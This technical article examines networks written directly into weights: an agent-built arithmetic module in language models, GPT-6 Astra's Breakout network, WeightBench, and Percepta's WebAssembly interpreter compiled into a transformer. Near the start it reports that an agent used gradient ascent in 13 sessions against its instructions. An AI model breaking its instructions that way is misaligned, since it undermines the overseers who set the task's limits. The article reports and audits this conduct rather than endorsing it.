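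In two sessions, the agent also needed the validation scores for long numbers. One addition module scored 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24 before the agent revised it, and one multiplication module scored between 52% and 94% on numbers of 14 to 20 digits. The algorithm does not depend on length, but the agent's method of locating digits in a long prompt may depend on it. In the other 18 sessions, every validation request returned 100% at every length.

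The phrase "without training" needs a small qualification, because an audit found that in 21 of the 55 sessions the agent had used small numerical searches to choose some constants. In 13 of those sessions it used a form of gradient ascent, against the letter of its instructions. But the agent never backpropagated errors through the model (the usual way of calculating how to change weights) or fitted any weight to the answers of task examples. The searches set things like how the model encodes positions, so the algorithm still came from the agent.

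### Effects on the rest of the model

To test whether adding a calculator damages the language model around it, Rivadeneira Quintero compared the modified and unmodified models on 1,023,000 positions of Wikipedia text, running both at the same numerical precision. For one addition module, the probabilities of every possible next token were identical at every position. For another, the most likely token changed at three positions, where two tokens had been almost tied. Only the agent itself has checked the other eight modules.

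He tested the later modules more thoroughly. These 45 modules are for multiplication and several reasoning puzzles. Four exceeded his limits for side effects. The worst changed the most likely next token at 44 of every 10,000 positions, and one of Gemma's multiplication modules lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 percentage points. Most of the rest caused no measurable change on the Wikipedia text. LoRA changed the models' predictions on that text far more.

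The gates that protect the model also limit when the modules work. An addition module works only on its own question template, so it does not help with a sum inside a word problem. The modules can also be sensitive to hardware. On an Apple laptop, three of Qwen's five multiplication modules gave the original model's wrong answer to the 20-digit problem, as if the new parts had never switched on.

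Rivadeneira Quintero plans to release the code, test sets and transcripts once a peer-reviewed venue publishes the work. Until then, the results rest on his own account. The fingerprints will let others check that he didn't change the tests afterwards, but nobody else can yet try the modules on problems they choose themselves.

### A sum that a perfect score can miss

Such problems are easy to find for the addition modules. According to the agent's reports, all ten modules check for carries only within a limited window of columns. Depending on the module, a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make it fail.

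To build an input of this kind, choose a last column that produces a carry, put eight columns that sum to 9 to its left, and finish with an ordinary column:

| Column | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Second number | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Digit sum | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
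| Correct answer | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer with a five-column window | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correct answer is 8,000,000,003, because the carry travels from the last column to the first. Suppose a module checks only five columns to the right for a carry and assumes there is none if it finds only nines. It gets the last six digits right, but for the other four the carry starts outside the window, so it writes 7,999,000,003. With an eight-column window, it gets only the first digit wrong and writes 7,000,000,003. These wrong answers are predictions from the stated design, not recorded outputs.

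Random tests rarely contain such sums. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10 of 100 cases and to 10 or more in 45 of 100. In a sum of n columns, there are n − r places where a run of r nines can begin directly to the left of another column. The chance that a random sum breaks a module is therefore roughly

0.45 × (n − r) / 10^r.

For 30-digit numbers, about one sum in 9,000 would break the module if a run of five nines is enough, and about one in ten million if it takes eight. The test has 3,000 sums, many of them much shorter, so the expected number that break the module is about 0.15 for a run of five and 0.0001 for a run of eight. A module that fails at five nines would therefore score 100% about six times out of seven, and one that fails at eight would almost always do so.

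Sums with long runs of columns that add to 9 may be quite common outside random tests. Whenever two numbers add up to a power of ten, every column to the left of the first one that carries sums to 9. For example, checking that 4,821,307 and 5,178,693 add up to a budget of ten million involves a run of six. For a module that fails on runs of five or six, this sum is harder than almost any random sum of 30-digit numbers.

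The window is a flaw in these designs that a transformer could avoid. An attention head could find the nearest column to the right that does not sum to 9, however far away, and check whether it produces a carry, which always determines whether a carry arrives. Only the length and precision that the host model can handle would then limit the module. A few hundred test sums with long runs of nines would have shown which modules need this repair. By contrast, anyone can check the argument that the word-reversing network works on every word within its limit.

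### Networks written in a single reply

Rivadeneira Quintero's agent worked for hours with a program that could run the model. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model can also write a working network in one go. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra had the game's code but no tools, so it could neither run the network nor train it. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of trial-and-error training.

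The post also covers reading and repairing networks and includes a larger network for the board game Go. Press reports stressed the novelty, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* compared Astra's changes to genetic engineering. But in the same article, Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggested that Astra had probably learned from earlier experiments in which people did such things by hand.

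Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute replicated the Breakout result over three days, with Astra's networks scoring 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515, whereas the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra had evidently not copied a known network from its training data. In two other games, Astra's networks did slightly better than MIT's in Asterix (66 against 53) and only half as well in Seaquest (26 against 53).

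MIT's score of 25 for the trained network on Breakout probably reflects a poorly tuned baseline. Goworek and colleagues point out that other researchers have reported scores of about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, although the scoring may differ. The result is therefore better evidence that Astra can write a good network than that writing a network works better than training one.

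### Programs in network form

The weights give a good idea of what Astra had done. Only 815 of the 20,486 are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights have values in the hundreds, which makes its units switch fully on or off. No part of the network responds to the bricks. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and most are small.

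Goworek and colleagues then had two agents, one using Astra and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, translate the weights back into Python. The agents could analyse the weights but had instructions not to run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. This is strong evidence that the network contains an explicit rule, which a programmer could have written in a few lines.

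Andreas Maier made the same point days after MIT's post, arguing that writing a network from scratch amounts to compiling a program somebody has already designed. Matthew Honnibal objected that the post described very different set-ups in the same way. Some experiments gave Astra only raw weights, while others gave it Python or let it run the network. His objection mainly concerns reading weights and hardly affects the Breakout network, which Astra wrote in one reply without tools. Astra could, however, use up to 50 forward passes for the Go network. Goworek and colleagues add that the MIT researchers ran most of their conditions only once.

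If writing weights means compiling a program, it should work badly for tasks where nobody knows a program. Goworek and colleagues tested this by asking Astra, under the same conditions and without any images, for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its three networks averaged about 50% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. A template classifier, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, reached 82%, and a trained network of the same size reached 97%. The comparison was unequal because both of these had learned from real images. Still, people can recognize a 9 without being able to state the rule they use, and Astra's rule, written in terms of strokes and loops, recognized only about a fifth of the nines.

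Even when a program exists, the detour through weights has a cost. Lehmann measured it with 20 unpublished puzzle games. Language models received the source code of each game and then had to write something that could play levels they had not seen. He also trained the network with fixed layers on the levels that the models had been shown. For the four strongest models, with feedback on earlier attempts, the results were as follows:

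| Player | Episodes solved on new levels |
|---|---|
| Python program written by the model | 97–100% |
| Network designed and written by the model | 68–90% |
| Weights written for a fixed network | 33–56% |
| Same fixed network, trained | at most 11% |

Lehmann warns that the last two rows differ in more than method, because the models that wrote weights could read the rules of the game, while the trained network had only examples. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap comes from writing the weights rather than training them. The comparison with Python is cleaner because the same models had the same information, and the Python programs clearly did better. In the networks that the models designed themselves, which Lehmann calls "programs in network form", 93% of the weights were zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two.

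Written networks are also fragile. Lehmann checked 60 of them, and using a less precise number format for some of the calculations changed the decisions of 11. Adding random noise to the weights, as large as a single training update, removed most of the networks' success. One hoped-for advantage of writing a network instead of a program is that training could improve it later, but the standard training method that Lehmann tried destroyed what the weights had encoded.

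*WeightBench*, by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), tests how widely current language models can do this. Its 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and recognizing requests that no permitted edit could fulfil. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages other abilities or uses much of the budget. In the six writing tasks, which include networks for Breakout and Go, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.863 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.369 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0. All these scores come from a single random seed. They are lower bounds because Marasini and colleagues counted every run that their automatic checks flagged as a zero until someone reviews it.

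The two agents that were best at writing weights did much worse at repairing networks, where GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.571 (on nine of the 13 tasks) and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404. When the network was a language model, no agent came close to matching a repair made by training. These results are compatible with those for the arithmetic modules because the conditions were different. WeightBench limits how much of a network an agent may change, whereas Rivadeneira Quintero's agent could add thousands of neurons, follow a manual and run the model on practice problems.

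### Many algorithms in one model

A model can hold more than one written algorithm. Rivadeneira Quintero combined five modules in Qwen2.5-1.5B: multiplication, following objects as people swap them, working out who is lying, checking whether a walk ends where it began, and evaluating logical expressions. The combined model scored 41.05 on a standard set of reasoning puzzles, up from 19.95. A larger model in the same family, with seven billion weights, scored at most 35.01. The entire gain came from the six kinds of puzzle the modules cover, and the scores on the other 18 kinds did not change.

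Each algorithm makes the model larger. The five modules together add about 266 million weights, counting zeros, so around thirty modules of this size would double the model's size. Modules can also interfere with one another. In Gemma, none of the five multiplication modules could run alongside a module for tracking objects, because one or the other started to give different answers. The agent took a median of four and a half hours to build a module for a reasoning puzzle or for multiplication, and five sessions reached the 12-hour limit without a result.

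Even if modules were small and quick to write, a model with a thousand of them would be a collection of separate algorithms, not an interpreter that can run any program it is given. A thousand working modules would be strong evidence that the method works for many algorithms, but a user who needed another one, such as sorting a list by the last letter of each word, would have to wait for someone to write new weights.

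The module for logical expressions comes closest to running a user's program, because the expression the user types is, in a sense, a program. Given "not (True and False) or False", for example, the module works through one level of parentheses at a time, applying *not* before *and* and *and* before *or*. The agent designed this circuit without a ready-made algorithm in its manual. The language of these expressions can express very little, because it has no variables to store results in and no way to repeat a step.

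An interpreter for a richer language is also a single algorithm, so the methods that put multiplication into a language model could in principle put an interpreter there instead. The user would then supply other algorithms as programs in the prompt.

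## An interpreter written into a small transformer: Percepta's demonstration

In March 2026, Percepta announced an interpreter written into the weights of a separate small transformer rather than into part of a language model. The program goes into the prompt as tokens, and the transformer writes out the execution step by step.

Giannou and colleagues had already built an interpreter from transformer layers, but their machine has an unusual instruction set and feeds whole matrices back into the network. Percepta's transformer generates one token at a time, as a language model does. It executes WebAssembly, an instruction set that web browsers support. Tzamos chose WebAssembly partly because existing compilers can translate C and C++ into it, so programmers do not have to learn a new language.

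### From C to tokens

An ordinary compiler, running outside the transformer, translates the C program into the WebAssembly instructions that go into the prompt.

WebAssembly does most of its work on a stack, like the toy machine with PUSH and ADD, but it also has numbered memory cells, jumps and function calls. The program for 3 + 5 consists of four instructions between a pair of braces, and each instruction has a counterpart in the toy machine:

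| WebAssembly instruction | Bytes that follow it | Toy machine |
|---|---|---|
| i32.const | 03 00 00 00 | PUSH 3 |
| i32.const | 05 00 00 00 | PUSH 5 |
| i32.add | 00 00 00 00 | ADD |
| output | 00 00 00 00 | PRINT |

The prefix i32 stands for a 32-bit integer, which takes four bytes. The bytes are written in hexadecimal with the lowest first, so 03 00 00 00 is 3 and 2C 01 00 00 is 300 (44 plus 1 × 256). The zeros after the last two instructions are padding.

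The network in the code that Tzamos prints is tiny. Its 7 layers have 63,504 weights in total, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. Each layer has 5,184 weights for attention and 3,888 for the feed-forward network. The vectors have 36 numbers, and each layer has 18 attention heads, with queries and keys of only two numbers each. The network is about three times the size of the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote. The smallest Qwen model in the arithmetic experiments is almost 8,000 times the size of Percepta's network.

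### Adding 3 and 5

For this program, the transformer writes the following trace (the commit tokens are shortened):

| Tokens in the trace | Instruction | What the transformer looks up | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03 00 00 00 commit(+1) | i32.const | 3 in the program | 3 |
| 05 00 00 00 commit(+1) | i32.const | 5 in the program | 3, 5 |
| 08 00 00 00 commit(−1) | i32.add | 5 and 3 in the trace | 8 |
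| out(08) | output | 8 in the trace | |
| halt | end of program | | |

The trace has 17 tokens. Each of the first three instructions takes five tokens (four bytes and a commit token), which is the most that any instruction needs, according to Tzamos. The commit token, for example commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0), ends an instruction and records how much the stack has grown or shrunk. Tzamos does not explain sts and bt, which probably record whether the instruction stored a result on the stack and whether the program jumped ("branch taken").

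He also leaves out the calculations between tokens, but the operations he describes are enough to reconstruct how they could go. On the first pass, the transformer computes that it is at the first instruction, finds i32.const there and copies the lowest byte of the instruction's number, 03. The next three passes copy the other bytes, which are all zeros, and the fifth writes the commit token. The second instruction takes another five passes. On the eleventh pass, the transformer is at i32.add with two numbers on the stack. Attention heads fetch the lowest byte of each number, 05 and 03, and a feed-forward network adds them to get 08.

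Adding larger numbers requires carries. For 200 + 100, the lowest bytes add up to 300, which is more than a byte can hold, so the transformer writes 2C (44) and has to add 1 to the next byte. The addition modules for Qwen wrote the highest digit first, so they had to look ahead for carries. Percepta's transformer writes the lowest byte first, so the carry always comes from the byte it has just written. It can pass the carry along through attention, which gives later tokens access to intermediate results from the layers of earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

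### Keeping count

Before each instruction, the transformer needs two numbers: its position in the program and the height of the stack. A processor keeps these numbers in registers, small memory cells that it overwrites as it runs. The transformer cannot overwrite anything, so on every pass it recalculates both numbers by adding up all the changes so far. In the example, the changes to the stack are +1, +1 and −1, so its height after the third instruction is 1. The transformer calculates its position in the same way, adding 1 for an ordinary instruction and subtracting 5 for a jump back by five lines.

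With identical keys, attention returns the average of these changes, and multiplying that average by the number of tokens so far gives the sum. For example, if the program takes up 22 tokens, one for each brace, instruction name and byte, the third commit token is token 37. The average change at that point is 1/37, and multiplying by 37 gives 1.

A standard feed-forward network can only approximate the product of two variable numbers. The code Tzamos prints uses a gated feed-forward network, which computes two numbers from the vector, replaces the first with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by the second. If the first is the token count and the second is the average, the product is the sum. The same unit can square a number, which the transformer must do to look things up by address.

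### Finding an address

Each stack slot and memory cell has a numeric address. To read the value in stack slot 2, for example, the transformer must give address 2 the highest score. Keys made of a single number would not work for addresses in the middle, because the score would be the query times the key, so the largest or smallest address would always score highest.

Two numbers are enough. Tzamos gives address j the key (2j, −j²) and looks up address i with the query (i, 1). The score is then

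(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The term i² is the same for every key, and (i − j)² is zero only when j equals i, so address i always scores highest. For i = 2, addresses 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 3, 4 and 3. If the score used +j² instead of −j², the largest address would always score highest.

The formula also corrects errors smaller than 0.5 in the queried address. If rounding turns the query for address 2 into one for 2.1, address 2 still has the highest score because it is the nearest whole number. Giannou and colleagues needed a separate layer to clean up rounding errors, whereas here every lookup by address corrects some of them.

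However, this correction depends on hard-max attention. The right address scores only 1 higher than its neighbours. With standard softmax, it would get only about 47% of the attention if all the neighbouring addresses were occupied, and most of the rest would go to the two addresses beside it. Percepta's construction uses hard-max, but the printed code calls the standard attention function in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, and that function uses softmax. The construction and the code are compatible if the queries are large enough. If every query is 50 times larger, for example, softmax gives each neighbour less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the attention.

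### Two values at one address

The sum 3 + 5 exposes a gap in this scheme. The first instruction puts 3 in slot 1 of the stack, and the third puts 8 in the same slot. When the program outputs the top of the stack, it looks up slot 1 and finds two entries with the same key, (2, −1), and therefore equal scores. Tzamos specifies that attention averages the values in a tie, which would make the output 5.5 instead of 8.

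He describes the lookup as returning the value "most recently stored" at an address, but nothing in the key indicates which entry is newer. The system must have some rule for choosing the latest entry, or it could not run programs that change a variable. The construction by Li and colleagues, for example, always takes the rightmost match.

The weights could include such a rule. The key could contain a small bonus that grows with each token, so that a newer entry scores higher than an older one at the same address. The bonus has to stay below 1 throughout the run, or a new entry at a neighbouring address could score higher than the right one. Over a million tokens, each token can therefore add at most a millionth. For address 100 the scores are around 10,000, where 32-bit numbers are about a thousandth apart, so many entries would still tie. 64-bit numbers are spaced much more closely.

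Alternatively, the software that stores the keys could delete an old entry whenever a new one has the same key. This is easier and works for runs of any length, but the harness would then handle part of the memory, so the weights alone would not fully describe the machine. The harness's part would be small, because the deletion rule is the same for every program and doesn't involve deciding what to compute.

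### Addresses above 4,096

Large addresses are a problem even if the program writes to each of them only once. The scores grow with the square of the address, but the correct address's score is still only 1 higher than the next best. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 4,096 squared. Above that it can represent only every second whole number, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow, so rounding can erase a difference of 1.

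When the program reads address 5,000, the exact scores of cells 4,999, 5,000 and 5,001 are 24,999,999, 25,000,000 and 24,999,999. In 32-bit arithmetic, all three round to 25,000,000. If the cells hold 3, 8 and 10, the program should read 8 but gets the average, 7. It then continues with the wrong number and shows no error message.

How much this matters depends on what number format Percepta used, which Tzamos does not state. The code he prints doesn't set one, so PyTorch would default to 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the same encoding works for addresses up to about 95 million. A different encoding could also avoid the problem, but he describes only the key (2j, −j²).

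A limit of 4,096 would be severe for C programs. WebAssembly allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes, so even one full page would contain many cells that the transformer could not tell apart. The demonstrations may not reveal such a limit, because a Sudoku grid has only 81 cells and a solver can run with very little other memory.

### A faster search

A standard transformer compares each query with every earlier key. In a run of a million tokens, each head makes a million comparisons for the last token and about 500 billion in total. Percepta's network has 126 heads, so long programs would be very slow with this method. The announcement's main technical contribution is a way to find the best-matching key without checking every key.

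It relies on the geometry of the keys, which can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper. The keys for addresses 0, 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (2, −1), (4, −4) and (6, −9), which lie on an arch. A query is a direction on the same sheet, and the score measures how far a point lies in that direction. If a ruler is held at right angles to the query and slid across the paper in the query's direction, the last point it touches has the highest score.

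That point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Along the arch, the scores rise to a maximum and then fall, as in 0, 3, 4, 3. The software can therefore start in the middle, check which side has higher scores, and discard the other half, repeating until one point is left. For a million points, this takes about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of points instead of the number itself.

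Searching these keys is faster because the points are kept in order. The hull does not reduce the number of addresses to search, since every point on the arch is on the hull's outline, but it can help with repeated writes to the same address. If newer entries have a small bonus, they lie slightly above the older ones, which then fall inside the outline. No query of this kind can select the older entries again, so the software can delete them. The store of keys and values then grows only with the number of addresses in use, rather than by about two kilobytes per token at 32 bits per number, or two gigabytes per million tokens.

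Percepta calls this "exponentially faster inference". The phrase is accurate for a single lookup, where the work falls from t to log t. For a full run of t tokens, the work falls from about t² to about t log t, which is a factor of roughly 25,000 for a million tokens. This speedup is large only in comparison with a transformer that scans every earlier token, since an ordinary interpreter reads a memory cell directly, without searching.

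The fast search also requires replacing PyTorch's standard attention function, which scores every key, with a separate program that maintains the hull. The model still does the computation, because under hard-max attention this program returns the same value as a full scan would, apart from any rule it adds for ties. Tzamos's description of the model as "completely standard", with no need for custom attention code, applies to the network as printed but not to the fast version.

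Existing language models cannot simply switch to the faster search. Their heads typically use queries and keys with 64 or more dimensions, and Tzamos notes that the method extends to three dimensions but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that. The heads also use softmax, which is computed from the scores of all the keys. He proposes approximating softmax by retrieving only the k best matches from several nested hulls, in time that grows with k plus the logarithm of the number of keys.

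### How fast it runs

The most impressive demonstration is a Sudoku solver. People wrote it as an ordinary program, a compiler translated it, and the transformer executed it. The solver completed a famously hard puzzle by the Finnish mathematician Arto Inkala in under three minutes. Tzamos cites this result to dispute the claim that models cannot solve such puzzles because they generate one token at a time and cannot take back a wrong guess. A solver can record a wrong guess, discover the contradiction and write a new value later in the trace. He thinks the real obstacle was that hard puzzles require very long traces.

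He is right that generating tokens one by one does not rule out backtracking, but the result does not show that a language model could find such a method on its own. The programmer supplied the strategy, and the transformer carried it out without a fatal error.

Tzamos gives the speed as more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. At five tokens per instruction, that is 6,000 instructions a second. If every instruction took only one token, it would be 30,000. A processor that executes a billion instructions a second is therefore between about 33,000 and 170,000 times faster:

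| Task | Percepta's transformer, at 30,000 tokens a second | Processor, at a billion instructions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 (17 tokens, 4 instructions) | 0.6 milliseconds | 4 billionths of a second |
| One million instructions, 5 tokens each | 2 minutes 47 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| Three minutes of Sudoku (5.4 million tokens, at least 1.1 million instructions) | 3 minutes | from about 1 millisecond |

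The announcement claims "millions of steps in seconds". At the stated speed, a million tokens take 33 seconds and two million take just over a minute, so the claim holds if a step means a token and "seconds" can include a minute or more. If a step means an instruction, a million steps may take almost three minutes.

The network is slow because it uses all of its 63,504 weights for each token. An instruction of five tokens therefore takes more than 300,000 multiplications, even if it only adds 3 and 5, which a processor does with a circuit built for addition.

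The machine is fast, however, compared with earlier constructions. Even the efficient simulation by Li and colleagues writes out each number bit by bit. Percepta's machine writes whole bytes and uses at most five tokens per instruction, so it can run a nontrivial C program to completion while someone watches, which is much faster than an existence proof requires.

### Which C programs

Percepta's examples are much narrower than its claim that the transformer executes "arbitrary C programs". All the instructions in the printed program work on 32-bit integers. The limit of five tokens per instruction suggests that the network handles nothing larger, because a 64-bit result, at eight bytes, would take nine tokens in the same format.

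This need not rule out programs with larger numbers or decimal fractions. A compiler can replace one operation on 64-bit numbers with several on 32-bit numbers, and it can replace floating-point operations with integer ones, as compilers have long done for processors without floating-point circuits. The program becomes longer and slower but computes the same result. Tzamos does not list the instructions that Percepta's compiler accepts or those that the network executes directly, so it is unclear whether the compiler makes all the necessary replacements.

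Many C programs also open files, read the clock, wait for typed input or send data over a network. WebAssembly has no instructions for these things and leaves them to the surrounding software. Percepta's transformer has an instruction for output, and a program can receive its input in the prompt. A C program that needs anything else from its surroundings cannot run on the weights alone. A bare processor has the same limit, so this is more a qualification of the word "arbitrary" than a defect in the machine.

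More accurately, the transformer runs C programs that compile to its supported instructions, get all their input at the start, and fit within its range of addresses. This is still a broad class, and it includes programs that nobody had in mind when Percepta calculated the weights. An adder or a Breakout player cannot run such programs.

### Is every run correct?

Tzamos also claims that "if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well." He calls this guarantee universal, unlike a good benchmark score.

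The reasoning behind it is sound. If the transformer executes every instruction correctly in every situation, it executes every program correctly, because a program is a sequence of instructions. People trust processors for the same reason, without testing them on every program they might run.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the weights implement each instruction correctly, and the announcement includes no proof that they do. Such a proof would have to cover rounding, the range of addresses and the choice between old and new values. The examples above show why it is needed, since the encoding as described fails on a repeated write to the same slot, and in 32-bit arithmetic it fails at address 5,000.

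The Sudoku run is strong evidence for part of the claim, that the instructions the solver uses work very reliably on the numbers it uses. At the stated speed, the model would produce about five million tokens in three minutes, and a wrong jump or a lost value would probably have ruined the result. A model that was right 99.9% of the time would have made thousands of errors.

The Sudoku result is much weaker evidence about everything else. A Sudoku solver rarely needs to divide negative numbers, multiply very large ones or use distant memory cells. Tzamos reports 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus without giving the number of puzzles, but testing a hundred more would mostly repeat the same instructions on similar values. Testing a few short programs that do quite different things would provide more evidence. The addition modules for Qwen also had perfect scores, although their design makes them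 fail on long runs of nines.

### A transformer without language

The network demonstrated in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* is not a large language model, despite the title. It is not trained on any text, and the tokens in its printed examples are bytes, instruction names and markers for the trace. It could not answer a question asked in English, such as "What is the sum of 3 and 5?"

Tzamos nevertheless describes a single model that first writes the program and then "switches to fast decoding mode" to execute it. Percepta demonstrated the execution, but in the Sudoku example the program came from a person and a compiler. A combined system would need a language model that recognizes when a calculation is necessary, writes a correct program for it and uses the result properly, just as a language model must when it calls an external tool.

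Tzamos lists several ways to combine the two, such as pairing the interpreter with a slower, more general model. He also suggests building large language models entirely with two-dimensional heads, so that they could use the fast search for everything. He writes that such models are "flexible enough to train efficiently", but he gives no training results and says Percepta is still exploring how much the restriction limits them. It might make a head poor at finding a relevant sentence, even though two-number keys are enough to find an address.

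The post is also unclear about where the weights came from. One sentence says the model "learns an interpreter", and the next says Percepta has built "compilation machinery" that generates the weights. Some readers took the first description literally. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use*, a post on a software company's blog, states that Percepta "trained a small vanilla transformer", which would make the demonstration evidence for the learning claim. The released software suggests that the weights were constructed rather than trained, because it calculates them from a description of the machine.

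### Why put the interpreter inside the model?

Early readers most often objected that a language model can already call an ordinary interpreter, which is faster and easier to check. Tzamos answers that a model that hands its calculations to a tool still cannot compute, just as humans still cannot fly after building airplanes. He adds that a system that cannot compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is".

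Even if that is true, an interpreter in the weights would not necessarily help. The arithmetic modules in Qwen multiplied 20-digit numbers perfectly but had no effect on how the rest of the model handled numbers. Likewise, the language part of a combined model could use a built-in interpreter as it uses a tool, by writing a program and reading the answer. Any deeper understanding would have to come from further training of the two parts together.

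Tzamos also argues that execution inside the model is transparent, because every intermediate step appears in the trace, while a tool returns only an answer. Tools are usually called that way, but an ordinary interpreter can print each step too, and the harness can add that record to the context.

The argument from speed is stronger for very short calculations. Starting a new Python process typically takes tens of milliseconds. Percepta's transformer can write 1,500 tokens in 50 milliseconds, enough for about 300 instructions, so it could finish a shorter calculation before Python had started. The advantage shrinks if the harness keeps an interpreter running in the background. It disappears if a full-sized language model has to generate every token of the trace, because at 100 tokens a second even 3 + 5 would take 0.17 seconds.

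The most interesting possible benefit is for training. According to readers who quoted the post when it appeared, Percepta claimed that the whole process is differentiable. Training could then send error signals back through a computation and adjust whatever led to it, which an external tool does not allow. If this worked, a language model could learn to write better programs from the errors in their results.

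Hard-max attention makes training difficult. Suppose a lookup reads address 2 when it should read address 3. Training works by measuring how the error changes when a number changes slightly, but moving the query from 2 to 2.01 still returns the value at address 2. The measured effect on the error is therefore zero, which gives no indication that the query should move toward 3. Training signals can pass through the values that the lookup returns, but not through the choice of address. The choice of each output token is just as abrupt, and a program of a thousand instructions may involve five thousand such choices.

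Tzamos proposes a softmax over the k best matches, which would give training some information about nearby addresses. It would also blend their values, which an exact computer must avoid. Existing methods for estimating error signals through abrupt choices may work here. Usefulness for training will remain unproven until someone trains a model through such an interpreter and reports the results.

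### The released code

Early readers also complained that Percepta had published neither the weights nor the compiler that produced them. But by late March 2026, Percepta had a public GitHub repository called transformer-vm, with a licence that allows anyone to use and modify the code. The repository is described as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights", and the description also mentions the fast search with convex hulls. Outsiders can therefore examine the construction in much more detail than the blog post allowed with its few lines of code.

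The *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a translation of the code for Apple's machine-learning library MLX, lists the software's main parts. One part describes the WebAssembly machine as a graph of elementary operations, a scheduler assigns each operation to a place in the network, and another part calculates the weights. The software also includes an ordinary WebAssembly interpreter for reference and a program that evaluates the graph exactly, without a transformer. If a result is wrong, comparing the outputs of the interpreter, the graph evaluator and the transformer shows whether the fault is in the machine's design or in the weights.

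The port can run the weights with either a standard store of keys and values or the convex hull, which supports the view that the hull is there for speed. It comes with four small C programs: hello, addition, collatz and fibonacci. The Collatz program takes a whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until the result is 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and no known formula gives the number of steps in advance, so the program needs the decoding loop.

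One of the port's commands is "specialize", and in compiler terminology, specializing an interpreter means fixing the program it will run and simplifying everything that depends on it. Tzamos said in March that Percepta's machinery could in principle put any program directly into the weights instead of the prompt. Percepta's later post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, seems to pursue the same idea. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, an automatically written summary, describes the post's aim as turning traditional programs into weights.

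A specialized network loses the generality that made the original demonstration interesting. It may need a shorter prompt, but it runs only the program compiled into it, like the networks for reversing words or playing Breakout. The general machine keeps the program in the prompt, and other people have since built versions of it. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) set out to validate Percepta's claims. The *WASM Interpreter Transformer* uses the same kind of quadratic keys, and a compiler calculated its weights.

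## Other computers compiled into transformers and into language models

A machine running a program has to store the program's variables and its current place in the program. Percepta's transformer stores them in a trace that grows with every step, and the first rebuilds of the system copied this design. Two later systems store them differently. Loom, from Columbia University, overwrites a fixed-size matrix, and Qwenputer uses a kind of memory that some released language models already contain.

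### Two rebuilds of Percepta's machine

Oskar Austegard, a software architect with no background in machine learning, tested Percepta's claim without access to its code or weights. He had an AI coding agent rebuild the machine from the blog post. The rebuild took a day and a half on a cloud computer with no graphics processor. The agent also wrote the account of the work on austegard.com.

The network has the same dimensions as Percepta's, but it uses only 5 of the 18 attention heads and 964 compiled weights. It implements a stack machine with twelve instructions, including PUSH, ADD, SUB, jumps that depend on whether the top number on the stack is zero, and several that rearrange the top three numbers. The test programs computed Fibonacci numbers, powers of two, sums and products, and checked whether numbers were odd or even. Every trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token.

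These tests confirm that Percepta's address lookup works in weights that somebody else calculated. They do not support the post's description of the result as a "general-purpose computer". A program for this machine can reach only the top three numbers on the stack, so to read a number further down it has to discard the ones above. If each number has a fixed size, such a machine is not universal, even with an unlimited stack.

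The project's repository, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, describes a later version with 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly. Its numbered memory cells remove this problem, and it also has function calls and a way to compile C. The fastest implementation runs 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds. Standard attention would have to compute about 720 billion scores per head for this run, so the implementation must use a shortcut to find its memory cells. Where the arithmetic happens also needs checking, because the new instructions include multiplication and division, and a standard feed-forward layer can only approximate the product of two variable numbers. If the code around the network does the multiplying, the weights only choose the operation.

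Before compiling the full machine, the agent spent five of the project's thirteen phases trying to train one. At best, 39 of 50 traces had no errors. The trained network fetched both numbers from the stack perfectly and learned when to add them, but it often got the sum wrong.

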